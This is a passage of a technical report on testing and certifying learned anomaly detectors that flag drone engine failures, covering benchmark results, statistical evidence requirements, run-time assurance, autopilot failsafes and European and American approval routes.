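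AeroTSBoost applies LightGBM to 18 simple statistics for each channel in a window, such as the mean, range, change from start to end and typical step between readings. On held-out ALFA flights, its ranking score was 0.93. Principal component analysis, a classical method that learns only from normal data, scored 0.22, barely above the 0.18 expected by chance. This is a warning for builders who have no labelled faults, although other unsupervised methods may do better.

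On UAV-SEAD's natural anomalies, the method's event F1 was 0.53 with a plain split by time, 0.48 with a gap between the training and test data, and 0.41 on unseen flights. These figures are optimistic because Wei and colleagues chose the thresholds using the test labels, which would not be available in flight, and they describe the results as diagnostic for that reason. A version with only basic statistics also scored 0.41 on unseen flights, so the extra features did not improve the method's alarms there.

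The average also hides large differences between faults. AeroTSBoost's ranking score on unseen flights was 0.66 for errors in position data from an external source, but 0.41 for mechanical and electrical trouble, the category closest to an engine failure. Each test contained only about six mechanical and electrical events. For a builder who needs to detect engine failures, that category's row in a results table is more useful than the overall score.

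*Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* (Tan, Minn and colleagues, 2025) tests a different design, RADD, in simulation. RADD combines a vote among five unsupervised models with 44 rules about normal flight, which cover five phases of a mission from initialisation to landing. It flags a log entry if the entry breaks a rule or most of the models classify it as anomalous. RADD flagged an average of 93.84 percent of entries across six faulty recordings, and 2.33 percent of entries in a normal one.

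That average gives equal weight to very different cases. In one recording the roll sensor reads 180 degrees throughout, and in another the barometer's status flag is stuck at zero, so a one-line rule catches both completely. Two other recordings contain strong wind but no defect. The drone completed its mission in one of them, so a health monitor that flagged 97 percent of that flight could be raising a false alarm. RADD flagged 68 percent of entries in the hardest case, an actuator running at 70 percent of its capacity, which resembles a partial loss of power.

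The rules alone matched the complete system in five of the six recordings. The learned models helped only with the weak actuator, where they raised detection from 28 to 68 percent. This is useful to whoever verifies the software, because a rule is easier to check than a model. The rules also made the output easier to understand. In a trial with 20 students, 18 identified the anomaly from RADD's output and three from the raw data.

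The false-positive rate comes from very little data. The published percentages are consistent with a normal recording of about 171 entries, of which four or five were flagged. A rate of 2.33 percent would produce 84 false flags an hour at one log entry a second, and 840 at ten a second. Tan and colleagues note that most of the false flags were isolated, so a persistence rule could remove them. RADD would also be too slow to score every entry at ten a second, because one of its five models takes about 1.25 seconds per entry on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer that a drone can carry.

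The table collects the main results. The precision figures for TGTV and LightGBM are calculated as above.

| Detector | Test data | Precision | Recall | F1 | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Diffuse to Detect*, memory bank | ALFA, flights possibly mixed | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.990 | Affiliation scoring |
| TGTV | ALFA, held-out flights | 0.939 | 0.902 | 0.920 | About 88 false flags an hour |
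| LightGBM, tested alongside TGTV | ALFA, held-out flights | 0.970 | 0.805 | 0.880 | About 35 false flags an hour |
| AeroTSBoost | ALFA, held-out flights | | | 0.874 | Threshold chosen with the test labels |
| RADD | Six simulated recordings | | 0.938 | | 2.33% of normal entries flagged |

The rows do not form a ranking because their test setups differ. For example, AeroTSBoost uses windows more than twice as long as TGTV's and labels some of them as faulty before the fault has begun.

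### Measures that match the requirement

A detector for a flight role needs three results that none of these papers reports together: the share of failures flagged before the deadline, the number of false alarms per hour of normal flight, and the full spread of detection delays. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes a research measure similar to the first, which counts an anomaly as detected only if the detector flags it within the first k time steps. With 50 readings a second and a 6.5-second limit, k would be 325.

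An average delay can hide alarms that come too late. If a detector flags 20 failures after 2 seconds and three after 8 seconds, its average delay is 2.8 seconds, well inside the limit, but the three late alarms count as misses, or 13 percent of failures. The tester must also count a failure with no alarm as a miss, because leaving it out of the delay statistics can make the average look better when the detector misses difficult cases.

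Detection delay should be measured from the loss of thrust until the alarm reaches the software or person that has to act. It includes the time to fill a window, run the model, satisfy the persistence rule and send the message. A test on a desktop computer can omit most of this time.

A false alarm can also count as a detection if it happens to come just after a failure. If a detector raised 88 alarms an hour at random times, about one engine failure in seven would be followed by an alarm within 6.5 seconds by chance. The tester should estimate this chance detection rate from normal flights and report it next to the measured detection rate.

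A useful test report might read: "Of 60 engine failures in cruise, the detector flagged 57 within 6.5 seconds, flagged two later and missed one. The median delay was 2.4 seconds. In 210 hours of normal flight it raised four false alarms, three of them in climb." An engineer can compare each of these numbers with the limit set for it, but can't do that with an F1 score of 0.92.

### How much a clean test proves

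Suppose a detector catches all 23 of ALFA's engine failures in time. Its true missed-detection probability m could still be well above zero, because a detector that misses one failure in ten would also catch 23 in a row about 9 percent of the time. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of m at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − m)²³ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/23) = 0.12

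A detector with a perfect result on ALFA could therefore still miss 12 percent of engine failures. To show that the miss rate m is below 1 percent, the detector must catch 299 failures without a miss. If it misses one, the test needs 473 failures, and if it misses two, the test needs 628.

False alarms follow a similar rule, with hours in place of failures. If alarms occur independently at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95 percent upper bound on λ of about 3/T. For ten alarm-free minutes, roughly what 15 percent of ALFA's normal flight provides, the bound is 18 alarms an hour. Even if the claim of zero false positives in *Diffuse to Detect* were correct for the whole test set, it would not rule out a rate that high.

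The next table applies both rules to the limits derived earlier for the example drone.

| Requirement | Evidence needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| Misses at most 1% of engine failures | 299 failures |
| Misses at most 0.2% | 1,497 failures |
| Misses at most 0.01% | About 30,000 failures |
| At most one false alarm per 1,000 hours | About 3,000 flight hours |
| At most one unneeded glide landing per 10,000 hours | About 30,000 flight hours |
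| At most one false parachute release per million hours | About 3 million flight hours |

Recording 299 failures would take relatively little flying. The ALFA team recorded 23 in less than 80 minutes of flight, and at that pace 299 would take about 17 hours. The false-alarm requirements are much harder to meet because nobody can speed up normal flight. Ten drones that each fly two hours a day would collect 3,000 hours in five months, but they would need about 410 years to collect 3 million.

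These are minimum figures, and they assume that every failure is an independent sample of what the drone will meet in service. Scoring 299 windows from 23 failures does not meet that condition. Nor do 299 failures from a few afternoons, because all the failures in one session share the same weather, battery and pilot. A common approximation for the effective number of samples is

effective n = n / (1 + (b − 1) × ρ)

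where b is the number of failures per session and ρ is the correlation between results in the same session. With 13 failures per session and a correlation of 0.2, the 299 failures count as only 88, and the bound rises from 1 percent to 3.4 percent.

The bound also applies only to the mixture of conditions in the test. If the builder spreads 299 failures evenly over climb and cruise, light and strong wind, and flights with and without a payload, each of the eight combinations has about 37. If the detector misses none of the failures in one combination, the bound for that combination is nearly 8 percent. An operator who later flies mostly loaded climbs in strong wind can't rely on the overall bound of 1 percent.

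Repeated attempts weaken the result as well. A detector that misses exactly 1 percent of failures has a 5 percent chance of passing the 299-failure test. If a team tests ten such detectors, each on fresh failures, and reports only a passing result, it has about a 40 percent chance of having one to report. The team should record every attempt and decide in advance when the test will stop.

A detector that meets the requirement can still fail the test. One that misses 0.5 percent of failures, half the permitted share, has only a 22 percent chance of catching 299 in a row. To have a 90 percent chance of passing, a detector must miss no more than about one failure in 2,800. A team that expects its detector to be only slightly better than the requirement should plan a larger test that allows a few misses.

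### What other evidence can add

Simulation can produce thousands of engine failures overnight, including ones too low or too close to a stall to try with a real aircraft. If a detector catches all of 10,000 simulated failures, the upper bound on its miss probability is 0.03 percent, but only for failures like the simulated ones. If 5 percent of real failures were of a kind the simulator lacks, and the detector missed half of those, its real miss probability would be at least 2.5 percent, and more simulated runs would not reveal this.

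Tan and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their simulator offered few environmental settings, and they don't generalise from it to every fault a drone might have. In RflyMAD, a network trained on simulated flights did little better than guessing on real ones.

Before using simulated failures as evidence, the builder has to show that the simulator accurately reproduces whatever affects the detector. A simulation can match the real flight path to within a metre and still have far too little vibration and sensor noise. The builder should therefore also fly a sample of failures, simulate the same flights with the same wind and weight, and compare the detector's anomaly scores and detection delays. If the median delay is 2 seconds in simulation and 3 seconds in the air, the simulated delays are too short to use without a correction.

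Comparing simulated and real flights is more convincing if the builder uses the simulation to predict the real results before flying. Agreement in 20 pairs of simulated and real flights would support using the simulator for typical failures in those conditions. It would only weakly support using it for rare, slow detections, because 20 flights may not include any.

Some builders test a detector by adding an artificial fault to a recording of a real flight. This can work for a sensor whose reading the autopilot doesn't use. It fails for an engine stop, because the recorded aircraft still had thrust and its autopilot never reacted to losing it. It also fails for an airspeed sensor that the autopilot relies on, because the recorded autopilot never reacted to the false reading. Those cases need a closed-loop simulation, in which the autopilot responds to the fault.

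Injecting faults in flight tests the detector with real air, sensors and autopilot, but the fault is artificial because a software command stops a healthy motor cleanly. Ground tests can show how closely this matches a real failure. A technician can run a motor on a stand with a worn bearing, a failing speed controller or a weak battery, and record the current, vibration and rate at which the propeller slows. If a commanded stop produces the same pattern in the channels the detector uses, it is a reasonable substitute for that fault in flight tests. If a worn motor slows over five seconds and the commanded one stops in half a second, the builder needs to reproduce the slower decline in flight.

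A motor stand can't reproduce changes in airspeed and height, and its rigid mount vibrates differently from an airframe. But the stand is well suited to testing the computer, because the builder can feed recorded sensor data to the actual flight hardware, interrupt a cable, overload the processor and measure how long the alarm takes.

Fleet records are the best source of data on false alarms. The operator can run the detector on normal commercial flights, recording its alarms without letting them trigger any response. Those hours count towards the 3,000 only if the aircraft, sensors, software version and thresholds are the same as in the intended use. The log must also show when the detector was running, because hours when it was switched off or had no data don't count.

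Somebody then has to investigate each alarm and record those with no fault found as unresolved, since counting them all as true or all as false would bias the rate. Missed failures leave no alarm to investigate, so the operator has to search maintenance and incident records for them. At one engine failure per 1,000 hours, 3,000 hours would contain about three failures, which is too few to measure the miss rate but useful for checking whether injected failures look like natural ones.

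### The limits of proof by testing

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) distinguishes systems that act only on demand from those that operate continuously. A system that acts on demand, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown, has a required probability of failure per demand, while a continuous system needs a limit on failures per hour. An engine-failure detector needs both requirements, because it must not miss an engine failure when one occurs or raise false alarms the rest of the time.

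Demands are rare in service but quick to test. If the engine fails once per 1,000 hours and one test takes 20 seconds, testing runs 180,000 times faster than service. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, found that such a speedup can make even very low failure probabilities testable for slow systems. It doesn't help a flight-control system that handles ten inputs a second, because testing it takes about as long as operating it.

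If a flight-critical system were required to fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights, its mean time to failure would have to be about 10 billion hours. Testers running a single copy would expect to wait 1.1 million years for one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would expect to wait 114 years.

They also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the improvement as programmers find and fix errors. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 by the sixth error. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 errors to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

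Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing tends to reveal the frequent errors first, so the remaining ones take longer to find and each fix improves reliability less. In data from a military-style command and control system, nearly twelve times as much testing produced less than a fourfold increase in the mean time to failure. They also cite large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation.

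A fix can introduce a new error, so confidence in the fixed system requires another long run without failure. This is especially true of a learned detector, because retraining can change every weight in the network. A builder who retrains the detector after one false alarm can't simply carry over the failure-free hours from the previous version.

Flight testing can feasibly verify some drone requirements but not others. Butler and Finelli use "ultrareliability" for failure rates below one per 10 million hours. EASA's limit for accidental activation of a termination system at SAIL V is that rate, and the limit for a catastrophic failure at SAIL VI is ten times stricter. Demonstrating the SAIL V rate by flight testing alone would take about 30 million hours without an accidental activation, more than 20 times the flight hours in the Dutch DCRO study. A modest fleet could fly enough hours to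 support a claim of one false alarm per 1,000 hours.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level. The standard also acknowledges that demonstrating very high reliability this way is extremely difficult.

### Starting from an expert's confidence

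The calculations so far use only the test results, not what engineers know about the design. Bayesian methods include that knowledge as a prior belief, which the test results then update. But if the prior is optimistic, the conclusion can depend more on it than on the tests. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) accept that expert judgement will remain part of such arguments and seek conservative conclusions from it.

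The approach works as follows for the drone. Suppose an engineer is 90 percent confident that the detector misses at most 1 percent of engine failures, and makes no other claim. The most pessimistic belief that fits this statement puts a 90 percent chance on a miss probability of exactly 1 percent, and a 10 percent chance on a detector that misses everything. The probability of missing the next failure is then

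0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109

If the detector then catches 23 failures in a row, it cannot be useless, so the most pessimistic belief has to change. The worst remaining case is a 10 percent prior chance that the detector misses about 5 percent of failures, a rate that matters but could still let it pass the test. The probability of missing the next failure falls to about 1.2 percent.

The 1.2 percent figure is not directly comparable with the 12 percent bound from the same 23 failures, because the 12 percent is an upper limit with 95 percent confidence and no prior, while the 1.2 percent is an average that depends on the engineer's claim. If the engineer were only 50 percent confident, the average would be about 2.2 percent. No number of tests without a miss can bring the average below 1 percent, because the engineer's original claim is consistent with a miss probability of exactly 1 percent.

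Using a prior helps more with false alarms, though still not enough to meet the strictest limits. If we start with 90 percent confidence that false parachute releases occur at most once per million hours, and then see none in 3,000 hours, the worst-case expected rate is about one per 71,000 hours, which is 14 times the one-per-million limit. After 40,000 hours without a false release, it would be about twice the limit. Without a prior, it would take 3 million such hours to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate meets the limit.

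The conclusion then depends on the evidence for the 90 percent. An engineer could support it with a simple design, a verified threshold on a single sensor, or a long record with a nearly identical detector. High scores on ALFA would be poor support, since they come from minutes of flight and the claim concerns a million hours. The test flights also have to represent real operations, as they would without a prior.

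## Deciding what an alarm may do in the aircraft

Flight tests can't verify the strictest false-alarm limits, so a designer may have to restrict the detector to a milder response for which more false alarms are acceptable. The table orders the options by how much the alarm may do without a person's agreement. Regulators classify automation differently. The examples use the drone whose engine stops in cruise.

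| What the alarm may do | Example | Error that becomes dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Write to the log | An engineer reads it after landing | A miss, if mechanics have dropped another check because of the detector |
| Advise the pilot | A warning appears on the pilot's screen | A missed or late alarm, if the pilot has no other sign of the failure |
| Ask for confirmation | The pilot must accept a glide before it starts | A late alarm, because the pilot's answer takes time too |
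| Limit the flight envelope | The autopilot stays within gliding reach of a field | A false alarm that blocks a climb or turn needed to avoid an obstacle |
| Start a reversible failsafe | The drone turns towards a field and glides | A false alarm that lasts until the drone is too low to climb away |
| Start an irreversible failsafe | The drone stops its motor and opens a parachute | Any false alarm, however brief |

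Misses remain dangerous in the lower rows, especially if the pilot has stopped watching for failures that the software is supposed to handle.

A parachute release cannot be undone, and even a reversible failsafe such as a glide can be undone only for a limited time. If the drone starts its glide at 120 metres and needs 30 metres to climb away safely, the pilot or the software has 45 seconds to discover that the engine is healthy.

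The aircraft can also respond first with an action that does almost no harm if the alarm is false. One control law in Bauer's flight tests used the elevator only to hold airspeed. With the throttle left at its cruise setting, a healthy drone under this law flies level, while one with a dead engine sinks at two metres per second. Switching to this law prevents a stall and also tests the alarm, because the two cases differ by 10 metres of height after five seconds. Sinking air could still make a healthy drone descend as if its engine had failed.

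### How PX4 responds to failures

PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* lists the autopilot's responses in order of increasing severity: warning, holding position, returning, landing, stopping the motors and flight termination. By default, most failsafes first put the aircraft in Hold mode for a set time so the user can notice the problem and switch modes. Moving the control sticks during this delay does not cancel the failsafe. When two satellite receivers disagree, the aircraft resumes its mission if they agree again during the hold, but not after it has started to return or land.

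This delay suits a brief sensor fault better than an engine failure. A fixed-wing drone circles in Hold mode, and if its control law also holds altitude, it slows towards a stall without engine power. A five-second hold would use half of the 10 seconds available in the earlier example. Return mode also relies on the engine. When several failsafes trigger at once, PX4 takes the most severe action, which may not suit the failure.

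PX4 can detect a failed motor by comparing the current it draws with the current expected for the command. The alarm stays on until the motors are disarmed, because the response may stop the motor and make it look healthy again. PX4 does not act on failures detected in flight unless the operator enables this.

A related check in PX4 limits how a drone can fly after an alarm. It applies to drones that take off vertically and then fly on wings, with a separate motor to push them forward. If that motor's throttle stays high while the drone is flying on its lifting rotors and moving forward much more slowly than commanded, PX4 blocks any switch to winged flight until someone restarts the autopilot. A strong headwind can cause a false alarm, but the drone loses only range because it can continue on its lifting rotors.

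Flight termination turns off all the controllers and moves the outputs to preset positions, which can release a parachute. According to PX4's *Flight Termination Configuration*, there is no way to recover from it, and a companion computer (a second onboard computer) can command it. A learned detector is likely to run on that computer. If the detector's software can send the command directly, a programming error could let a detector meant only to advise terminate the flight, the most dangerous action in the table.

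### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance puts a simple, verified system around a function that engineers can't fully verify. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the idea to the "simplex architecture" of 1998, later described as using a highly reliable controller to protect a more capable one. The current standard is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also known as F3269. It calls the unverified part the complex function. If that part is a learned autopilot, the system works like this:

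1. An input manager checks incoming data for impossible values, late messages and conflicts with known physical behaviour.
2. A safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour, the learned autopilot's commands, or both with a trigger threshold.
3. If the threshold is crossed, the monitor selects a recovery function, such as a simple autopilot that levels the wings and lowers the nose.
4. A switch sends the recovery function's commands to the aircraft instead of the learned autopilot's.
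5. The monitor may return control to the learned autopilot once its behaviour is acceptable again.

The trigger threshold lies inside predefined bounds, and the whole arrangement has failed if the aircraft crosses them. Suppose the bound is a minimum airspeed of 13 metres per second, and the drone loses 1 metre per second every second. If detecting the problem, switching and lowering the nose take two seconds in total, the threshold must be at least 15 metres per second. An allowance of 1 metre per second for measurement error raises it to 16. A higher threshold gives more protection against a stall, but gusts will trip it more often. ASTM advises designers to specify an acceptable false-alarm rate and to prevent frequent switching back and forth.

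The arrangement protects the aircraft only where at least one monitor can detect the problem and at least one recovery function can deal with it. ASTM calls this region the coverage and forbids use of the system outside it. If the monitor works at every height but the only recovery function is a glide that needs at least 40 metres of height, the first 40 metres of the climb are outside the coverage. The designer then has to add a recovery function for low heights or find another way to make the climb safe.

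Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the protective parts need the same assurance level as the complex function's job. If a learned autopilot does a level A job, the parts that bound it must reach level A. This is feasible only if the protective parts are much simpler than the autopilot. The designer can then update the learned part with less new certification work.

### When the learned part is itself a monitor

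In ASTM's arrangement, a verified safety monitor checks a complex function. The learned detector in a drone's health monitor checks the sensors, but it can't serve as ASTM's safety monitor, because that has to be an assured function. The designer can instead treat the detector as the complex function and its alarm as a request, such as "start the glide", which a simple, verified gate accepts or rejects.

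For the example drone, the gate might allow a glide only if the drone is above 40 metres, a field is within reach, and the pilot has not cancelled the glide. It might allow a parachute release only if a sensor that the detector doesn't use shows the drone falling faster than 5 metres per second. A false alarm in level cruise then can't open the parachute unless that sensor is also wrong. The gate also keeps the parachute closed during a controlled glide, when the drone sinks at 2 metres per second.

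A gate can block a bad request, but a failure that the detector misses requires a verified backup that acts without the detector. For instance, the autopilot could lower the nose and start planning a glide whenever airspeed falls below 15 metres per second. A drone holding altitude slows to that speed five seconds after the engine stops. Planning takes another 3.5 seconds, so the total is 8.5 seconds, within the 10-second limit.

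The linear detector that Keipour and colleagues tested took 2.28 seconds on average to raise an alarm, which would cut the total to about 5.8 seconds and widen the margin from 1.5 seconds to 4.2. But the drone could survive even if the detector missed the fault. If the control law holds airspeed and lets the drone sink, the backup would have to check for unexpected loss of height instead.

### Combining the detector with an engine-speed check

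ArduPilot's *Internal Combustion Engines (ICE)* describes a conventional check in which the software treats the engine as stopped if its measured speed falls below a threshold, which the builder sets under the idle speed. On a drone with an onboard starter, the software then tries to restart the engine. An electric drone could use a similar check on propeller speed.

Suppose the learned detector and the engine-speed check each miss 5 percent of failures. If either may raise the alarm, the pair misses a failure only when both miss it. With independent misses, the probability is

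0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25 percent.

Now suppose that one miss in ten has a cause that affects both, such as a voltage drop that resets the speed sensor and the detector's computer together. Shared causes then account for 0.5 percent of failures, and each method misses another 4.5 percent independently:

0.005 + 0.045 × 0.045 = 0.007, or 0.7 percent.

Most of the remaining misses come from the shared cause. If the builder halved the independent misses of both methods, the total would fall only to about 0.55 percent. A separate power supply for the speed sensor could prevent more misses than a better network. The calculation also assumes that both methods can detect the failure. The engine-speed check misses a lost propeller, so for that failure the pair is only as good as the learned detector alone.

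RADD, the detector from Tan and colleagues, combines rules with learned models, and their misses can be far from independent. In the simulated crash, the rules flagged 98.64 percent of entries and the models 91.89 percent. If their misses had been independent, the two together would have flagged 99.9 percent, but the models flagged nothing that the rules had missed. With the weak actuator, the models alone flagged 64 percent of entries. Adding the rules raised this to 68 percent, compared with about 74 percent if the misses had been independent.

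False alarms follow the opposite pattern. The next table assumes one false alarm per 100 hours from the learned detector and one per 1,000 hours from the engine-speed check. In the last row, the two alarms must come within three seconds of each other.

| Rule | Missed failures, if independent | Missed failures, with one miss in ten shared | False alarms, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned detector alone | 5% | 5% | 1 per 100 hours |
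| Engine-speed check alone | 5% | 5% | 1 per 1,000 hours |
| Either may alarm | 0.25% | 0.7% | 1 per 91 hours |
| Both must alarm | 9.75% | 9.3% | 1 per 60 million hours |

The final figure is far too optimistic if anything can set off both alarms on a healthy drone. A wiring fault that did so once per 10,000 hours would by itself cause the pair to raise a false alarm that often. Vibration could also set off both. ArduPilot warns that a combustion engine can shake the inertial sensors enough to fail their consistency checks before take-off. Newer versions let the operator skip those checks while the engine runs, which removes both the false alarms and the protection the checks provide.

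A designer can use both rules on the same aircraft. Either alarm could warn the pilot and switch the autopilot to holding airspeed, while the parachute would deploy only if both alarms sounded. ASTM allows several monitors but requires an arbitrator, which resolves conflicts between them so that the switch receives exactly one instruction.

### Measuring what a monitor is worth

In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) propose three measures for weighing the failures a monitor catches against the harm its false alarms do. Safety gain is the hazard the monitor removes, residual hazard is what remains compared with a perfect system, and availability cost is the useful work lost to the monitor's interventions. They developed the measures for monitors of image-recognition models, but the same comparison works for a drone flown with and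 without a detector.

Suppose the engine fails 100 times in 100,000 flight hours, and 40 of those failures end dangerously without a detector. With one, six do. The detector also causes one unneeded landing per 1,000 hours, and 2 percent of these are dangerous, which adds two. If a perfect system would have had no dangerous landings, then

safety gain = 40 − (6 + 2) = 32

residual hazard = 6 + 2 = 8

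availability cost = 100 interrupted flights.

One false alarm every 10 hours would cause 10,000 unneeded landings, 200 of them dangerous. The safety gain would be 40 − 206 = −166, even though the detector would catch just as many engine failures.

A tester can measure these quantities by running the same simulated scenarios with and without the monitor. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) reviews studies that do this, including one on aircraft taxiing. For drone emergency landings, Guerin's team scored the safety of each landing zone to compare the zones chosen with and without a monitor. They stress that the test data must represent real operations, and that the results apply only to the model and operational domain tested. The tester must also decide how bad each outcome is, which an F1 score does not measure.

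*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) applied the three measures to a network that finds the runway in images from a landing approach. The network's monitors checked whether the aircraft was in the specified approach zone, whether the image resembled the training images, and whether the network's internal values resembled those from correct detections. The figures are shares of all 2,212 synthetic test images.

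| Monitors used | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Approach zone | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 |
| Image appearance | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| Internal values | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the network's errors but rejected more than three good images for every bad one. Their misses were close to independent, since full independence would have left a residual hazard of 0.100. Combining the monitors therefore worked about as well as it could, but Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

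A low residual hazard can be misleading by itself. On images with heavy added noise, the appearance monitor reduced it to zero by rejecting every image. Similarly, a drone that landed at the first sign of anything unusual would have a good record on engine failures but would rarely finish a flight. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) reports a better balance between safety and availability for a monitor that learns readable rules about conditions such as weather and image contrast. On the paper's driving data, it improved safety more than competing monitors while maintaining availability.

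### Computing limits and loss of the detector

ASTM requires the designer to account for every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery. A fast average is therefore not enough if the detector sometimes has to wait while its processor plans a route. RADD is slow because one of its five models refits its training data for every log entry, while the other four take about 10 to 20 milliseconds each. Removing that model would make RADD more than ten times as fast, but the builder would have to retest it and decide what happens when the remaining four models split evenly.

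Memory and computation can also be limits. The memory-bank version of *Diffuse to Detect* makes a prediction for each row of data, at 50 rows a second, and each prediction contains 19 groups of 14 numbers. Storing every prediction from 10 hours of normal flight at four bytes per number would take nearly 2 gigabytes. Comparing each new prediction with all 1.8 million stored ones would take about 24 billion multiplications a second. A sample of 10,000 predictions would need only about 11 megabytes, but it might leave out rare, healthy manoeuvres and cause false alarms.

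PX4 can refuse to arm the motors if the processor load is above a limit, but the detector can still fall behind or lose a sensor in flight, so the designer has to decide what the drone does when that happens. One PX4 failsafe sends the drone home while it still has enough battery to get there. If the battery supplies no estimate of remaining flight time, this failsafe never triggers and the user gets no warning. A learned detector should instead report that it is unavailable, and the autopilot could then keep the drone within gliding distance of a field.

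Losing the detector should not usually end the flight, because the aircraft may still be healthy. If the detector's computer crashes once per 1,000 hours and each crash opens the parachute, false releases will occur at 1,000 times the limit of one per million hours set earlier. Losing the autopilot may justify ending the flight, because nothing may be left to control the aircraft. ArduPilot's *Advanced Failsafe Configuration* describes an optional system in which a second microcontroller ends the flight if it loses contact with the main one.

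A parachute may also need its own trigger, since a crashed autopilot cannot release it. *Add External Flight Termination Feature to Autdupilot per ASTM F3322-18*, a post on ArduPilot's forum, explains that the parachute standard F3322 requires a trigger that is independent of the autopilot and can stop the rotors. PX4 accepts a signal from such a trigger. It can also monitor the parachute system and start a return or landing if it is missing or unhealthy.

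### What the pilot can and cannot add

With an alert such as "Anomaly score 5.2", the pilot still has to work out what has failed and what to do. An alert such as "No thrust. Gliding to north field. Cancel within 4 seconds" gives the problem, the aircraft's response and the deadline for cancelling it. If the detector can't isolate the fault, the alert should make that clear, for example "Losing speed at full throttle. Engine or airspeed sensor". Most of the students in Tan and colleagues' trial could identify a fault from the rule it broke, but they were not flying a drone with seconds to decide.

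If detection takes 2.3 seconds and planning takes 3.5 seconds, the pilot of the example drone has 4.2 seconds, including any radio delay, to notice the alert, understand it and answer. In one simulator run of the US Airways Flight 1549 emergency, the NTSB allowed 35 seconds for the pilots to recognise the loss of thrust and choose a course of action. The designer therefore has to decide what the drone does if the pilot does not answer. If it acts only with the pilot's approval, a correct alarm becomes a miss when the pilot is distracted. If it acts unless the pilot vetoes the action, as with PX4's hold delay, the detector needs error rates almost as low as for an automatic failsafe.

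Each real alarm the pilot fails to act on adds to the missed failures, as in the earlier example, and the pilot may still accept too many false ones. If the detector raises one false alarm every 10 hours and the pilot rejects 90 percent of them, unneeded landings fall to one per 100 hours, which is still 100 times the limit of one per 10,000 hours. A remote pilot also relies on data from the same sensors as the detector, so a blocked airspeed tube can give both a wrong airspeed.

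ASTM's example of run-time assurance treats the pilot as the unassured function. In a ground-collision avoidance system like the one on U.S. Air Force F-16s, software takes control from a pilot who is about to hit the ground, because even a licensed pilot can become disoriented or incapacitated. The standard also allows a person to be the recovery function, and Nagarajan and colleagues note that autonomous flight tests commonly use a safety pilot this way. The safety pilot watches one aircraft and is ready to take over at any moment. A remote pilot who supervises several drones and looks up only when an alarm sounds does not provide the same protection.

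## What aviation rules ask of a learned detector

An operator who wants a detector's alarm to start a glide or open a parachute usually needs an aviation authority's approval first. Authorities examine a detector only as part of the aircraft or operation they are approving, so how closely they examine it depends more on where the drone flies than on how the software works.

### European approval routes

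EU law divides drone flights into three categories. The open category covers low-risk flights, which need no authorisation. The drone must weigh under 25 kilograms and stay within the pilot's sight and below 120 metres. Flights in the specific category need an authorisation from the national authority or, for some standard operations, a declaration by the operator. In the certified category, the drone and its operator need certificates, and the pilot may need a licence.

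The example drone can fly over empty fields in the open category without any authority reviewing its detector beforehand. Flights beyond the pilot's sight normally fall in the specific category, where SORA determines the operation's SAIL. EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) explains who then examines the design.

| SAIL | Who examines the design | Form of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
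| I to III | National authority | Mostly declarations from the designer |
| IV | EASA | Design verification report |
| V and VI | EASA | Type certificate, as for a crewed aircraft |

EASA (2021) originally applied the design verification report to SAIL III as well, but the boundary has since moved. At a low SAIL, the report is still compulsory when an operator claims a high level of robustness for a technical mitigation. If the operator makes that claim for a parachute triggered by the learned detector, EASA also examines the detector, even at SAIL II.

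A health monitor can fall under several parts of SORA, depending on what it does. EASA's *SORA AMC GM to Part-UAS Issue 1 Amendment 3* lists the safety objectives that concern design. An automatic failsafe fits naturally under objective 5, on system safety and reliability, and a warning would fall under objective 20, on the pilot's displays and controls. A detector that only reads logs after landing belongs with the operator's maintenance procedures.

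### American approval routes

In the United States, most small drones fly under Part 107. Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight* describes Part 107 as covering aircraft up to 55 pounds (25 kilograms). Part 107 requires no airworthiness certificate, but the drone must stay within sight unless the FAA grants a waiver. The FAA therefore has little reason to examine the detector unless a waiver application relies on it.

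Larger drones can fly under exemptions from section 44807 of the aviation code. Rupprecht Law's *Inspection Programs for Unmanned Aircraft* explains that the FAA approves a manufacturer's inspection programme for such a drone only if it finds the programme adequate. If the operator wanted to use a maintenance detector to change how often mechanics inspect the engine, the FAA would review the detector as part of that approval. *FAA Final Rule Opens New Inspection Options for Single-Engine Turbines* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that drones will also be able to use inspection programmes written by the manufacturer or the owner from 11 January 2027.

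A manufacturer can also seek a type certificate. Standard airworthiness rules fit few drones, so the FAA writes criteria for individual models. The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2023), for example, proposes criteria for a security drone. A detector on a drone certified this way has to satisfy the criteria for that model.

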